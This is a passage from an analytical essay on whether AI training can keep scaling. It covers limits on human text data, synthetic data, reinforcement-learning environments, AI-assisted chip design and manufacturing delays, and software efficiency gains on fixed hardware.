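The amount of data needed therefore grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, data must grow about 2.2-fold. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 41 trillion tokens, and the run extrapolated for mid-2028 would need about 460 trillion.

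The stock of human text is smaller than that. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion tokens, which developers would use up between 2026 and 2032. By the formula above, a single training run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP would need all of it, and the fivefold trend reaches that size around the start of 2028. A run could reach that limit later, because part of today's training compute goes to reinforcement learning, which needs little new text.

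A developer can train on the same text several times. If four readings were as useful as four times as much text, the stock of text would support 16 times as much compute, because the text needed grows with the square root of compute. That would allow about 20 more months of growth at fivefold a year. The assumption is generous, because a model learns less from each additional reading.

**Larger models.** Developers could also enlarge the model without adding text. For 300 trillion tokens and a matching model of 15 trillion parameters, the re-estimated Hoffmann formula gives a removable loss of about 0.023. Limited data accounts for 0.011 of this, so even an infinitely large model would remove only about half. These values are far outside the range the formula was fitted to, but they show why compute can't replace data indefinitely.

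**Synthetic data.** Models can generate their own training text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of the compute needed to train on it. If developers keep everything a model of the same size generates, total compute is a third higher than for training alone. If they keep one token in ten, generating the data takes over three times as much compute as training on it. The text also has to contain something the model hasn't already learned. A proof checker can supply that by rejecting wrong proofs, but nothing comparable exists for most essays or business plans.

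**Environments for reinforcement learning.** An environment is a task with a way of scoring attempts, such as a broken program and a set of tests. Genewein and colleagues think that data from models' own interactions, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome a shortage of text relatively smoothly. This is plausible for programming and mathematics, where developers can produce many new tasks. In other fields, people still have to do much of this work, and OpenAI's agents needed help with most of their environment-building tasks.

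Long tasks also use up calendar time. In each round of training, the model learns from one set of attempts before starting the next. A nine-month run has time for about 6,600 rounds if each attempt takes an hour, but only 274 if each takes a day. Running more copies of the model wouldn't add rounds. As the time horizon grows, calendar time could become a tighter limit than the number of environments.

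### Can AI speed up the hardware?

If AI improved chips quickly enough, the inputs would become part of a feedback loop. The loop has one fast part and two slow ones.

Software for existing chips can improve quickly. AMD describes using OpenAI's Codex and other agents to help write code for its processors. Such code can speed up installed chips as soon as it works, but only up to their peak speed.

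In **chip design**, AI has already produced optimised circuits for production chips, according to Genewein and colleagues. In November 2026, OpenAI claimed gains of up to 14% on AMD designs. That figure is self-reported and describes the best result, not the typical one. Even if a whole chip delivered 14% more computing per dollar, that would equal only about five months of the existing trend.

A better chip design can help training only after the chips have been made and installed. AMD says its work with OpenAI influenced its MI400 chips and now extends to the MI500, so what the companies learn from one generation mostly benefits the next. The first systems from their 6 GW agreement of October 2025 were due to start running in the second half of 2026, about a year later, even though the chips were already in development when they signed it.

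**Chip production** takes longer still to expand. AI might help engineers find defects or adjust machines, but more output eventually requires more factories. TSMC plans trial production with its A14 process in 2027 and mass production in 2028. It expects one new factory in Tainan to start mass production in the first half of 2027 and another to start a year later. Manufacturing equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive, compared with three to six months before. GlobalFoundries signed a contract for one packaging component in October 2026, but it should not increase output until the first half of 2028.

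These delays mean that each generation of chips must be much better than the last for gains to compound. Suppose AI-designed chips take two years to go from design to widespread use. Each generation would then have to be twice as fast as the last just to match the present 1.41-fold yearly improvement. To produce fivefold yearly growth in compute without extra spending, each generation would have to be 25 times better, or 125 times better if the delay were three years. Shortening the delays would help most, but most of them involve construction, machinery and testing, where better reasoning saves only part of the time.

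### Could software improve on fixed hardware?

Eth and Davidson think software could keep improving quickly on fixed hardware. In their report for Forethought, they estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months, a compromise between eight months, based on the compute needed to train language models, and about four, based on the price of running them. They also cite an analysis in which individual improvements made after pre-training, such as better prompting or tools, often matched the benefit of a fivefold increase in training compute. If efficiency kept doubling every six months on fixed hardware, the ECI would rise about 7.4 points a year, half its recent pace.

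Sceptics reply that progress in methods would slow without larger experiments. If efficiency improved only 1.5-fold a year, as it has for pre-training at small scales, the ECI would rise about 2.2 points a year on fixed hardware, and the time horizon would double every 28 months. Forethought's evidence from other kinds of software is mixed. In one analysis covering several decades, nearly half of the algorithm families hardly improved on large problems, while about a quarter took less than a year, on average, to double in efficiency.

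A direct test would keep a research group's chips constant for a year or two, give it steadily better AI assistants, and measure whether its methods improved as fast as before. No leading company has a commercial reason to run that test while it can still buy more chips. A shortage of power or chip packaging could force a company to run it.
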